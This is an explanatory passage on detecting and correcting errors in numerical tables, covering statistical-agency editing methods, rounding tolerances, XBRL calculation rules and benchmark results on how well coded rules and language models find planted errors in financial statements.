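
| | Revenue | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
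| Operations | 3,250 | 3,550 | 300 |
| Finance | 110 | 10 | 100 |
| Provisions | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Exceptional items | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Result before tax | | | −140 |

In each row, revenue minus costs should equal the balance, and the four balances should add up to the result before tax. The rows for operations and provisions break the first rule, and the four balances add up to 460 instead of −140. The program tries reversing the sign of each of the five balances and swapping revenue with costs in each row except operations, where other parts of the survey determine the two amounts. These eight yes/no choices give 256 combinations. The only one that satisfies every rule changes the operating balance to −300 and swaps the provisions amounts, giving revenue of 90 and costs of 50. The balances then add up to −300 + 100 + 40 + 20 = −140.

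The Fellegi-Holt principle, which is to change as few figures as possible, gives a worse answer here. Correcting the operating balance and swapping the two provisions figures changes three figures. A program can satisfy the rules with only two changes by correcting the operating balance and either raising provisions revenue from 50 to 130 or lowering provisions costs from 90 to 10, but the firm never reported 130 or 10. Sometimes several combinations of sign changes and swaps fit the same account, and Scholtus then chooses the one with the fewest changes. A condition that guarantees a single answer held for over 95% of the records at Statistics Netherlands.

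*Automatic correction of simple typing errors in numerical data with balance edits* (Scholtus, 2009) describes how balance rules can also help correct mistyped digits. In the firm's cost table from earlier, the parts add up to 580, but the total is given as 610. A reader can calculate what each figure would have to be for the sum to hold, and check whether it differs from the written figure by one digit. Changing one digit is enough for transport (12 to 42), personnel (420 to 450) and other costs (63 to 93), but not for capital (85 to 115) or the total (610 to 580). The test therefore narrows the possible typing errors from five figures to three. A second balance rule containing transport could show whether transport is the wrong one.

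Rounding differences need separate treatment because the Fellegi-Holt principle is to change as few figures as possible, regardless of the size of the discrepancy. A sum that is off by 1 therefore requires a change just as one that is off by 10,000 does. For this reason, De Waal and colleagues group very small discrepancies with the errors that a program can correct before the main search.

### Counting mistakes instead of figures

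Some mistakes vary too much for agencies to write a separate program for each. Scholtus reports in a 2016 article that Statistics Netherlands compared automatic corrections with those of its own staff and found that the staff often corrected records by swapping a cost with a revenue or moving part of an amount from one item to another. The Fellegi-Holt principle counts each of these corrections as two changes, so a program that follows it rarely makes them.

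Scholtus proposed counting edit operations instead of altered figures. An edit operation corrects one plausible mistake, however many figures it alters. He compares this with spelling. If someone types "lanet" for "planet", comparing the words position by position gives six errors, but counting the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to restore the word gives one.

Each operation has a weight, which depends on how often the mistake occurs. For a mistake g with probability p_g, the weight is

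w_g = −log(p_g ÷ (1 − p_g))

The formula comes from looking for the most probable explanation. If mistakes are independent, the probability that a particular set of them happened, and no others, is the product of p_g for each mistake in the set and 1 − p_g for each mistake outside it. Dividing by the probability that no mistake happened leaves the product of p_g ÷ (1 − p_g) over the set. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into the sum of the weights. The explanation with the smallest total weight is therefore at least approximately the most probable one. It may not be exactly so because the formula ignores how likely each mistake is to produce the particular wrong values in the record.

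If each mistake affects one figure and all mistakes are equally likely, with a probability below one half, the weights are equal and positive. The most probable explanation is then the one with the fewest wrong figures, which is the Fellegi-Holt principle. The principle therefore works well when errors are rare, independent and confined to single figures, but it can identify the wrong figures otherwise.

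Scholtus tested the method on artificial records of five figures with nine rules, including all four from the turnover example. He generated 2,000 correct records and added random errors of nine kinds. Five kinds put a wrong value in a single figure. The others swapped turnover with costs, reported part of one component of turnover under the other, or reversed the sign of costs or of profit. He kept the 1,025 records that contained one, two or three errors, and measured how well each method found the wrong figures:

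| Method | Wrong figures missed | Correct figures flagged | Records with exactly the right figures identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellegi-Holt, weights from error rates | 19% | 10% | 68% |
| Fellegi-Holt, equal weights | 13% | 8% | 76% |
| Edit operations, weights from error rates | 10% | 5% | 83% |
| Edit operations, equal weights | 6% | 4% | 87% |

Edit operations clearly did better, but the test favoured them because the program's list included every kind of mistake that Scholtus had introduced. When he removed the swap from the list and kept the weights, the program identified exactly the right figures in 71% of records, fewer than with the ordinary principle and equal weights. He had also expected the weights to help, but they did not on this measure.

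Daalmans and Scholtus turned the method into a mixed-integer program and applied it to 377 real records from a Dutch survey of trade and transport. Each questionnaire had 98 to 130 rules. They gave the program 15 operations that human editors had used on the same data, and treated the editors' corrections as the truth. With these operations, the program took 1,044 seconds, compared with 444 for the ordinary version, and finished 365 records within one minute each, compared with 373.

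In those 365 records, the editors had made 160 corrections of these 15 types. The ordinary program reproduced 18 of them and the extended program 32. The extended program also made 24 such corrections that the editors had not, compared with 10 for the ordinary program. Most of the corrections that both programs missed were missed because no rule required a change, which was usually the case for 116 of the 160. For example, an editor who can see that a firm doesn't trade knows that an amount for trade goods belongs under raw materials, but no rule compared those two amounts, so the programs didn't move it.

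To separate the search from the strength of the rules, Daalmans and Scholtus also planted errors in 1,080 consistent records from transport firms. They chose errors that affected at least one figure with several rules. The percentages show how often each method identified exactly the right figures:

| Planted errors | Fellegi-Holt | Edit operations, equal weights | Edit operations, weights from error rates |
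|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 per record, all types equally likely | 58.8% | 59.8% | (same as equal weights) |
| Up to 5, swaps, transfers and sign errors three times as likely | 41.7% | 44.4% | 56.8% |
| Up to 10, swaps, transfers and sign errors three times as likely | 28.6% | 30.5% | 40.1% |

This time the weights helped considerably, but every method got worse as the number of errors grew, even with strong rules. Part of the drop in the bottom row occurred because the software could not solve between 9% and 18% of the records within a minute, depending on the method.

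Records with many errors are common in practice. Daalmans and Scholtus based the number of errors they planted on 154 real transport returns that contained at least one error. Only 26 of these had exactly one wrong figure, and 90 had four or more, including 19 with more than ten.

### One mistake that changes many cells

Language models make some errors that suit the Fellegi-Holt principle, such as a single misread digit. A shifted column doesn't suit it. Suppose that a source has figures for 2021 to 2024, and that a model copies the last three years but starts the row for wages one column too early:

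| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 32 | 40 | 50 |
| Materials | 30 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 70 | 85 | 105 |

The parts fall short of the totals by 8, 10 and 10. At least one figure must change in each year, and changing any one of the three is enough. This gives 27 possible repairs that change three figures, and the Fellegi-Holt principle ranks them equally. A solver that returns only one repair might flag wages as wrong in 2022, materials in 2023 and the total in 2024.

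Moving the wages row one place to the left makes wages 40 and 50 in the first two years, and both sums then hold exactly. This leaves the last cell empty, and it must be 60 to match the total. The two exact matches are strong evidence that the row was shifted, because both values were already in the row and were not chosen to fit the sums.

The weights lead to the same conclusion. Suppose a model misreads one figure in a hundred and shifts one row in a thousand. With natural logarithms, each misreading has a weight of 4.6, so three have a total weight of 13.8, while one shift has a weight of 6.9. These error rates are invented, but an agency can estimate real ones from years of returns that its staff have corrected. To estimate them for a model, a reader would need corrected tables from that model and the same type of document.

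The smallest repair is sometimes wrong. In the turnover example, suppose the table should be in thousands of euros and the correct figures are 100, 60 and 40. The model converted turnover but copied costs and profit in euros, as 60,000 and 40,000, so one mistake produced two wrong figures. Under the Fellegi-Holt principle, the reader changes the only correct figure and gets a consistent table in which every figure is a thousand times too large. A program that tries dividing groups of figures by 1,000 would find the right table too, but it would need one figure from elsewhere to determine which of the two tables is in the right unit.

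Extra totals make such mistakes easier to locate. The small two-way table used earlier has 10 and 20 in row 1 and 30 and 40 in row 2. If the model repeats the figures of column 1 in column 2 but copies all the totals correctly, both rows fall short of their totals by 10 and column 2 falls short by 20. The smallest repair restores the 20 and the 40, which is right even though the two errors have a common cause. If the model also repeats the total of column 1, writing 40 for 60, column 2 adds up, but the rows, including the row of totals, fall short by 10, 10 and 20. Adding these amounts to column 1, adding them to column 2 or subtracting them from the column of totals would each repair the table by changing three figures. A program could detect that two columns are identical, but only the source shows which one is the copy.

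Errors can be dependent even when they don't share a single cause, because misreadings cluster on difficult pages. This weakens the case for assuming the smallest number of errors on those pages, where the reader most needs help.

### Which methods carry over

Of these methods, the search for recognizable mistakes is the easiest to apply to tables produced by language models. The sign algorithm needs only the rules and the figures in the table, and it corrects sign errors, which models make when they drop the brackets around a loss. Detecting a table in the wrong unit is harder without a tax register or last year's figures. The list of mistakes must also include some that surveys rarely require, such as shifted rows, repeated columns and missing lines.

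The Fellegi-Holt principle is more useful for deciding what to check than what to change. Agencies reserve automatic correction for records whose errors have little influence on the published totals, so a plausible but wrong replacement does little damage. A reader of a single table needs the actual figures. If the source is available, the reader can check the figures in the smallest repair against it, starting with any that appear in several equally small repairs. The reader can then give very high weights to the figures that prove correct and run a second search to look for the error elsewhere. In the wages table, checking a single year's wages against the source would reveal the shift.

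Implied rules matter less than they did in 1976. *An Integrated Framework for Rule-Based Data Editing* (Massoli, 2026), from Italy's statistical institute, separates finding a correction from verifying it. A program can propose changes by any method, and a separate check then tests the complete corrected record against the stated rules. The check doesn't need the implied rules, because any record that satisfies the stated rules also satisfies the rules that follow from them.

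Massoli applied this to 10,158 inconsistent returns from a household survey, using a partly random search that borrowed values from consistent returns. It corrected 10,146 of them. The other 12 lacked a value from an outside source, which the program was not allowed to invent. For 469 corrections, Massoli could also prove that no other correction would change values with a smaller total weight. In each case, fixing one broken rule required changes with a total weight of at least 1, and the correction's total was exactly 1. The same argument applies to the turnover example with equal weights, because at least one figure has to change and correcting turnover changes only one.

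Most of the rules in that survey determined which questions a household should answer, so the experiment provides little evidence about arithmetic in large tables. But the separation is useful for tables from language models, because a model can propose a repair and a simple program can test it. Massoli did not assess whether the replacement values were true, and the test cannot establish that, because the invented 130 for provisions would pass it.

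## When does a broken rule not mean an error?

A correct table can break a balance rule, very often because its figures have been rounded. For example, 10.4, 20.4 and 30.4 add up to 61.2. Rounded to whole numbers, they appear as 10, 20 and 30 with a total of 61, but the rounded parts add up to only 60. Changing the total to 60 would make the table balance, but the total would then be wrong. NCES's *Rounding Numbers and Percentages for Reporting in Text*, a standard of the US agency for education statistics, requires staff to round every figure from its original value. They can round 7.1748 to 7.17, but they can't round it to 7.175 first and then to 7.18.

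### How far rounding can move a sum

Suppose a publisher rounds n parts and their total to the nearest unit. Rounding changes each part by at most half a unit, so it can change their sum by up to n/2. Rounding the total can add another half. The discrepancy between the published total and the sum of the published parts is a whole number, so it cannot exceed (n + 1)/2, rounded down. When n is odd, the discrepancy can be that large only if every part is an exact half before rounding. For example, if the publisher rounds halves to the nearest even number, the parts in 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 each become 2 and add up to 6, while the total becomes 4.

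How often a correct table adds up exactly depends on E, the sum of the amounts that rounding adds to the parts. The rounded parts add up to a whole number that differs from the true total by E. If E is between −½ and ½, that whole number is the nearest one to the true total, so it equals the rounded total. If E is outside that range, the rounded parts don't add up to the rounded total.

With two parts, the two rounding errors are the coordinates of a point in a square with sides of length 1. The sum fails when the point falls in one of two opposite corners, each a triangle with an area of 1/8. If every point is equally likely, a correct table therefore adds up three times in four. Janson (2013), in *Euler-Frobenius Numbers and Rounding*, gives exact probabilities for any number of parts:

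| Parts | Limit on the discrepancy | Correct tables that add up exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 55% |
| 10 | 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% |

These figures hold if the rounding errors are independent and spread evenly, which is a reasonable assumption when the parts are much larger than the rounding unit.

Percentages pass slightly more often because their total is exactly 100 and needs no rounding. Two percentages always add up, apart from exact halves, since one rounds up when the other rounds down. *The Distribution of Sums of Rounded Percentages* (Mosteller, Youtz and Zahn, 2006; first published 1967) gives the chance of adding up to 100 as about 3/4 for three percentages, 2/3 for four and √(6/πc) for c percentages when c is large. *On Rounding Percentages* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1979) gives these results a firmer mathematical basis. Published tables behave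 much as predicted. *Rounding Probabilities* (Happacher and Pukelsheim, 1996) reports that, of 56 tables of three to eight percentages in a survey of statisticians, 34 added up to 100.0, 12 to 99.9 and 10 to 100.1.

### The cost of a margin

Accepting small discrepancies allows for rounding but also hides small errors. For example, rounding can produce a discrepancy of up to 5 in a table with ten parts in thousands of euros, so the check would use a margin of 5. If the original parts add up exactly, the table still passes when the model misreads 43 as 48 or skips a row worth 4.

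A narrower margin is usually better, because rounding errors mostly cancel and a discrepancy of 5 is extremely rare. For ten parts, the same probabilities give:

| Margin | Correct tables flagged | Misread last digits caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 94% |
| 1 | 10% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 63% |
| 5 | 0% | 23% |

The right-hand column assumes that the model misreads the last digit of one part and that every wrong digit is equally likely. Reducing the margin from 5 to 2 nearly triples recall for these errors and flags only one in two hundred correct tables. A mistake in the tens digit changes the sum by at least 10, so in practice every margin shown here catches it.

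Statistics Netherlands has used a margin of 2, which Scholtus (2018), in *Editing and Estimation of Measurement Errors in Administrative and Survey Data*, applied to 4,725 returns that wholesale firms filled in on paper for 2001. The returns broke balance rules 26,791 times, and adjusting the small discrepancies removed 42% of those failures. In a similar survey for 2007, when most firms used an electronic form that warned them about inconsistent amounts, the same adjustment removed 13% of the failures.

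Scholtus exempted the number of employees from this treatment. Firms report it as a plain count, not in thousands, so even a discrepancy of 1 must have a cause other than rounding. The same is true of votes or any other whole count that a model copies, so allowing a margin for these would only hide errors.

### Rounded figures in company filings

Companies in many countries file their accounts in XBRL, a format that labels each figure so that programs can read it. The original standard effectively required reported figures to add up exactly, which caused false alarms when figures were rounded. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022) gives the example of a company with debtors of €12,141,123 and cash of €45,441,321, which total €57,582,444. In millions, the company correctly reports 12.1, 45.4 and 57.6, but the first two figures add up to 57.5.

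Calculations 1.1, which XBRL International finalised in 2023, treats each rounded figure as a range:

| | Reported | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors | 12.1 | 12.05 to 12.15 |
| Cash | 45.4 | 45.35 to 45.45 |
| Sum of the parts | 57.5 | 57.40 to 57.60 |
| Total | 57.6 | 57.55 to 57.65 |

The ranges in the bottom two rows overlap between 57.55 and 57.60, so the unrounded amounts could add up, and the program accepts the figures. It would flag a total of 57.7, whose range starts at 57.65. When all the figures have the same precision, this test is the same as allowing a margin of (n + 1)/2 units. The overlap test also works when a company gives one figure to the nearest thousand and another to the nearest million. XBRL US, the American branch of the organisation, applies the same test to reported ratios.

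Some companies cut off the extra digits instead of rounding, so 12.1 stands for anything from 12.1 up to 12.2. The true total is then at least 57.5 and less than 57.7, so a reported total of 57.4 is an error, although it would pass the test for ordinary rounding. The user therefore has to tell the program which method the report uses.

The overlap test never flags figures that a company has rounded correctly, which suits a regulator that receives thousands of filings. Someone checking a single table from a model can look up flagged figures in the source, so they may prefer a narrower margin that catches more errors.

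### Parts that do not make up the total

A table can break a rule even when its figures are right, because some rules don't apply to every table. For example, a table of exports might give a total of 500, "of which" machinery is 200 and chemicals 120. The listed parts are not meant to add up to 500, so the reader can check only that their sum doesn't exceed it. This check is much weaker, since the table would still pass if the model misread 120 as 170.

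Calculations 1.1 doesn't solve this problem. XBRL International's guidance on the standard warns that a filing may contain enough parts of a sum to trigger the check but not enough to complete the sum. It therefore advises regulators not to require that filings be free of inconsistencies, at least in open reporting systems.

Statistical agencies also leave out figures on purpose. Statistics Canada prints an "x" where confidentiality law forbids publication and an "F" where a figure is too unreliable to publish, according to the list of symbols in Pannekoek and Zhang (2015), *Optimal adjustments for inconsistency in imputed data*. If a row reads 120, x and 50 with a total of 250, a program that treats the x as zero will find that the parts add up to 80 less than the total. Anyone could work out the hidden 80 by subtraction, so agencies normally hide a second figure too. The reader can then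 check only that the visible parts don't exceed the total.

When categories overlap, the parts can correctly add up to more than the total. If 70 of 100 people in a survey speak English and 60 speak French, the sum is 130 because some people speak both. The only valid rule here is that neither figure can exceed 100.

Economic growth statistics can fail to add up for a less obvious reason. To remove inflation, many agencies measure each year's growth at the previous year's prices and multiply the growth rates together, a method called chain-linking. Here is a made-up economy that produces only computers and food:

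| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Food | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 200 | 300 | 450 |

In an economy that makes only food and computers, each is worth 100 in year 1. Food output and prices stay the same, while computer output doubles every year and computer prices halve between years 1 and 2. At year 1 prices, total output grows from 200 to 300 in year 2, or by 50%. At year 2 prices, the computers made that year are worth 100, so doubling them in year 3 raises the total from 200 to 300, another 50%. The chain-linked total for year 3 is therefore 300 × 1.5 = 450, while the parts add up to 500. A table of food, computers and the total over the three years would break the sum rule even though all nine figures are correct. A reader should drop the rule for chain-linked series, or apply it to the same accounts in current prices, where the parts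 do add up.

Rules that link one year's figures to the next year's fail when a company restates its accounts. Suppose a company closed last year with equity of 900, then changed an accounting method and recalculated last year's figures, so this year's report opens with 870. A model that copies 900 from the old report and 870 from the new one has made no copying error, yet the closing balance doesn't match the next opening balance. The rule holds only if both figures come from the same report.

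### Figures that may be negative

A country that exports 400 and imports 450 has net exports of −50, so a rule against negative figures would flag a correct table. XBRL International's *Positive and negative values* gives the example of net profit (loss), a single label used for both profits, which are positive, and losses, which are negative.

XBRL US's *Negative Values* (2015) flags negative figures, such as accrued liabilities of −400,000, for a list of items that should not be negative. To stay accurate, it also needs a list of exceptions. Companies attach extra labels to some figures to mark them as adjustments, eliminations between parts of a group, or restatements, and a normally positive item may be negative under those labels. The rule skips these combinations of item and label. XBRL US's *Negative Values With No Dimensions* (2016) covers other items more simply, by testing only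 figures that have no extra labels.

The rule took effect in January 2016, and by the end of May XBRL US had removed 14 items from the list. It removed others in 2017 after finding more false alarms. "Other income" can be negative at an insurance company because it may include investment losses. Severance costs are estimates, so a company that overestimated them one year may report a negative cost the next. XBRL US keeps the items and exceptions in lists, so it can change them without rewriting the rule. A reader who checks many tables from a model could also keep a list of exceptions, adding to it whenever the source confirms a figure that the rule flagged.

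Brackets can make a correct table fail a check. A company may print interest expense in brackets to show that it reduces profit, but XBRL US requires it to file the expense as a positive number. If a report shows income of 100, interest of (20) and profit of 80, a model may write the interest as −20, which has to be added to income, or as 20, which has to be subtracted. Both copies are acceptable, but adding the 20 gives a profit of 120, a discrepancy of 40.

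### Using hard and soft rules together

Some hard rules have exceptions. National Records of Scotland's *Edit and Imputation*, which describes the processing of census returns, lists as a hard rule that nobody under 17 drives to school or work. It accepts that the rule may catch a few genuine cases, because the vast majority of the cases it catches are errors.

Soft rules are a bigger problem for a program that looks for wrong figures. If it ignores them, it misses implausible values. If it treats them as hard, it changes figures that are unusual but correct. Scholtus's method lets a soft rule stay broken at a price. The program must satisfy every hard rule, and among the possible repairs it chooses the one with the smallest value of

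D = λ × (weights of the figures changed) + (1 − λ) × (weights of the soft rules still broken)

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. When λ is 1, soft rules have no influence and the method reduces to the Fellegi-Holt principle.

Scholtus illustrates this with the record used earlier, in which turnover is 100, costs are 60,000 and profit is 40,000, but adds that the firm has 5 employees. The equation from that example stays hard, as do the rules that turnover is at most 550 per employee and that nothing except profit may be negative. The limits on profit, −10% and 50% of turnover, are now soft. Turnover has a weight of 2, costs 1, profit 1, employees 3 and each soft rule 2. With λ at one half, the possible repairs include:

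| Figures changed | New values | Weight of changes | Weight of broken soft rules | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | −59,900 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Profit and costs | 40 and 60 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Turnover and employees | 100,000 and 182 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The best repair is to change both profit and costs. With the hard rules alone, the program would change only profit and give a firm with a turnover of 100 a loss of 59,900. The earlier conclusion that turnover was wrong also no longer holds, because under the hard rule five employees could not produce a turnover of 100,000.

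Once the program finds changes that can satisfy every hard rule, it calculates the smallest total weight of soft rules that must stay broken. It then tries changing more figures, because an extra change may carry a smaller penalty than the broken soft rule it fixes.

Scholtus tested the method on 728 records of twelve figures from Dutch wholesale firms, after planting errors in about a fifth of the values:

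| Treatment of soft rules | Wrong figures missed | Correct figures flagged | Records with exactly the right figures identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 36% | 5% | 40% |
| Treated as hard | 23% | 13% | 37% |
| Soft, equal weights | 23% | 6% | 47% |
| Soft, weights from correct records | 25% | 4% | 52% |

In the bottom row, each soft rule's weight is the share of correct records that satisfy it. Treating soft rules as hard was worse than ignoring them on every measure except the share of errors missed.

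Soft rules helped less with real errors. Scholtus and Göksen (2012), in *Automatic editing with hard and soft edits*, used 580 returns containing mistakes that firms had made. The program flagged exactly the right figures as errors in 58.4% of records without soft rules, and in up to 64.5% with them. When every soft rule was treated as hard, no set of figures could satisfy all the rules for some records.

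Scholtus and Göksen also penalized large violations more than small ones. They replaced each soft rule with three limits, which 10%, 5% and 1% of correct records break, so that an extreme value breaks all three. On the planted errors, this raised to 56.5% the share of records in which they identified exactly the erroneous figures. A reader with a few tables from a model lacks the large set of correct records needed to calculate such limits or weights. Equal weights are a reasonable start, since they did better than both all-or-nothing ways of handling soft rules.

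### A faithful copy of an inconsistent source

Sometimes the mistake is on the page. Suppose that a report prints 120, 80 and 50 with a total of 260, because a typist hit the wrong key. Here are three ways in which a model might copy it:

| Model's table | Same as the page | Sum holds |
|---|---|---|
| 120 + 80 + 50, total 260 | Yes | No |
| 120 + 80 + 50, total 250 | No | Yes |
| 120 + 90 + 50, total 260 | No | Yes |

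The sum rule flags only the faithful copy of the source table. It passes both tables in which the model changed a figure, even though at least one of those changes must be wrong because they imply different totals.

The reader therefore has to choose what counts as a correct table. The alarm is false for an auditor or historian who needs a record of what the report printed, which is 260, but right for an economist who needs the true amounts and so should want the misprint found. The choice also affects any measurement of the rules, because this alarm raises the false alarm rate if the answer key is the printed page and raises recall if the key is the true figures.

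If the model copies the printed total and a program checks the sum, as suggested earlier, the auditor gets the printed figures and the economist learns that one of them needs checking against another source. If the model instead changes a figure to make the sum hold and doesn't say so, neither reader can tell from the table that the report was inconsistent.

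## How well do coded rules and language models find planted errors?

To measure a check's recall, a researcher needs tables with known errors. The usual method is to plant the errors, as Scholtus did in survey returns. The researcher changes one figure in a consistent table by a known amount, then runs the check on both the original and the altered copy. This measures recall on the altered copies and the false alarm rate on the originals.

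A researcher who plants errors has an answer key and can easily repeat the experiment thousands of times. But the researcher also chooses which kinds of error to test. Changing one figure by a few per cent resembles a misread digit, but not a column copied from the wrong year, where every sum is still correct.

### Fifteen coded rules

Silu Panda's *FinVerBench*, released in May 2026, tests a program and a range of language models on the same financial statements. The statements come from the XBRL filings of 43 large American companies, and each set has a balance sheet, an income statement and a cash flow statement. Panda changed one figure at a time by 0.5% to 25%, which gave 1,942 altered sets to test alongside the 43 unaltered ones.

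The program applied fifteen rules, for example that net income must be the same on the income statement and the cash flow statement. With a margin of only 0.01%, it produced these results:

| Planted error | Altered sets | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Between statements, such as two different figures for net income | 738 | 100% |
| Within a statement, such as a wrong subtotal | 516 | 31% |
| Between years, such as a wrong opening balance | 516 | 14% |
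| A change of a chosen size in any one figure | 172 | 32% |
| All | 1,942 | 52.8% |

The program flagged none of the clean statements. It also named the altered figure in 63% of the cases that it caught.

Whether the program found an error depended on which figure Panda had changed, and hardly at all on the size of the change. If a rule contains net income, changing that figure by 0.5% breaks the rule just as changing it by 20% does, but if no rule contains inventory, the program misses even a large error in it. The overall recall of 52.8% therefore depends heavily on the mix of errors Panda planted. Recall would have been 100% with only errors between statements and 14% with only errors between years.

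Widening the margin reduced the program's recall to 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%, and could not improve the false alarm rate, which was already zero. There were no false alarms because Panda had built the clean statements to satisfy the fifteen rules. For instance, Panda calculated missing total liabilities as total assets minus equity and left out companies whose filed figures were inconsistent. On ordinary tables, rounding and restated accounts would break some of the same rules.

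Panda also tested thirty rules. Recall and the false alarm rate both rose to 100%, which means the rules flagged every table and so couldn't distinguish tables with errors from clean ones. One added rule required capital expenditure to equal the cash a company spends on investing. Companies also spend cash on acquisitions and securities, which these simplified statements leave out, and on clean data the two figures could differ by more than 1,000%.

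### Models with a checklist

Panda then gave language models 105 of the sets, 43 clean and 62 altered. The prompt listed relationships to check step by step and included an instruction to ignore differences of one rounding unit or less. Fourteen models completed the test. A fifteenth, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not finish because 40 of its calls failed.

| Checker | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
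| Fifteen coded rules | 52% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 | 100% | 100% |

Nine of the fourteen models flagged at least 95% of the clean statements. Seven of those flagged every statement, so their answers didn't distinguish wrong statements from right ones, but they would still tie with Claude Sonnet 4 if ranked by recall alone.

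The models' arithmetic was mostly sound. Panda read GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms, and in 39 the model had correctly calculated a real discrepancy. In Cisco's clean balance sheet, for instance, cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, while total current assets are $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion is in assets that the simplified statement doesn't list. GPT-4.1 treated the three listed items as all of the current assets and reported an error, which a calculator would not have prevented because the arithmetic was correct.

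The prompt partly caused these failures, because its checklist asked whether cash, receivables and inventory equal total current assets. Most of the models thus failed for the same reason as the program with thirty rules, which also applied sums to incomplete lists. Panda wrote another prompt that tells models not to assume a list is complete, but has not yet compared the models on it. MiniMax M2.5 flagged every clean statement even without the checklist, so better wording may not be enough for every model.

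Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception. It flagged none of the 43 clean statements, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged all of them. Someone who switches to a newer model therefore needs to test it again on correct tables. Forty-three statements are too few to establish that Claude Sonnet 4's false-alarm rate is zero, and *FinVerBench* puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 8.2%.

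### Clues other than arithmetic

Some of Claude Sonnet 4's success came from a flaw in the planted figures. Panda raised 532 by 0.5% to 534.66 in a statement that otherwise gave whole millions. The model sometimes pointed to the stray decimals instead of a broken rule. After Panda rounded the planted values to match the rest of the statement, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%, still with no false alarms. Qwen3 235B fell from 94% to 84%, and Llama 4 Maverick stayed at 66%.

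Even 79% is well above the 52% that the coded rules achieved. The model may have used accounting relationships that the program lacked, or it may have memorized the companies' real figures during training. For example, Cisco's listed assets already fall $16.8 billion short of the total. If Panda had changed Cisco's inventory by 2%, the gap would only be slightly larger or smaller, and adding up the assets wouldn't reveal which gap was right. A model that had memorized the real inventory could still find the error. Panda acknowledges that the experiment can't separate memory from reasoning. Memory would help much less with the accounts of a small private firm.

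Panda treats the errors that the coded rules missed as work for a checker with more accounting knowledge. Some probably are, but others may satisfy every rule that applies to the printed figures, and no amount of accounting knowledge would reveal those. Panda excluded altered sets in which the changed figure wasn't printed, including three from the models' test, but a printed figure can still appear in no complete sum.

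### Which rule is broken?

To correct a table, a reader needs to know which rule it breaks and where. *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) sets models three tasks, using statements from companies' annual reports for 2024. In the first, the model receives one accounting rule and decides whether the table obeys it. In the second, it receives a list of rules and picks the broken one. In the third and hardest, the table may contain several errors, and the model must find every broken rule and the record that breaks it.

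Models did well when they had only one rule to check, but much worse when they had to choose between rules or find several errors. They mostly failed by leaving out violations or attributing them to the wrong place, which is a different weakness from the false alarms in *FinVerBench*. Asking about one rule at a time may therefore help.

The answer key in FinRule-Bench comes from programs that test each rule. A program with the same rules would score 100% by definition, so the experiment can't show whether models find errors that coded rules miss, only how far they fall short of the rules. Malarkkan and colleagues also kept each rule within one statement, so they did not test links between statements, such as the one between net income and the cash flow statement. Coded rules did best on these links in Panda's experiment.

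In *SEC-FinTables*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2026) used 103,395 tables, some as companies published them and others with planted errors. They marked errors cell by cell and divided detection into smaller tasks, so a model could get credit for one step and fail another. They conclude that both commercial and open models have "only partial competence" at finding inconsistencies such as totals that don't match their parts.

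In the 2025 FinAuditing test, a model also has to work out what the figures mean. Its 1,102 questions come from 218 XBRL filings and cover kinds of error that XBRL US has catalogued. Some questions ask which accounting concept a reported figure belongs to, others how two concepts are related, and others whether the figures satisfy the required calculation. According to *FinVerBench*, accuracy dropped by 60% to 90% when the answer depended on several linked documents. An XBRL filing stores the figures separately from the list of which items add up to which total, so a model has to combine the two before it can check any sum. A program can read that list directly, so there is little reason to use a language model for this when the filing is available. A scanned table has no such list, so a person or software has to infer it.

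### Errors in long documents

In all the tests so far, the model was told that it was looking at accounts and roughly what to check. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models whole documents and asked for every inconsistency. The test set, FIND, has 375 documents, including bond disclosures, company filings, employment reports and non-fiction books. Financial experts planted one inconsistency in each document, and each inconsistency took about two hours on average to create and review. In one school district's enrolment table, for example, the total is 5,155 but the rows add up to 5,208.

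GPT-5 found 64% of the planted inconsistencies and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 61%. GPT-5 found 68% of the numerical ones, which made up just over half of the set. Both models' recall fell by about 2.6 percentage points for every additional 10,000 tokens of document length, or roughly 17 pages.

Newer models do better. Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026), from the company where Lovering and most of the other researchers work, adds results for GPT-5.5:

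| Documents | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment reports | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 67% | 83% |
| Quarterly company filings | 73% | 84% |
| Municipal bond disclosures | 43% | 60% |
| Books | 52% | 63% |
| Average | 64% | 76% |

Long professional documents usually contain some mistakes already, so FIND has no clean documents from which to calculate a false alarm rate. Instead, experts examined the other inconsistencies that GPT-5 reported in a sample of the documents and judged 52.5% of them to be real. That figure is precision, the share of alarms that are right. Two experts working separately agreed on only 59% of the items and settled the rest by discussion.

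A precision of about one half is quite useful because a person can check a reported inconsistency much faster than they can find one. Experts told Lovering and colleagues that reviewing the tables in a long financial report takes about four hours.

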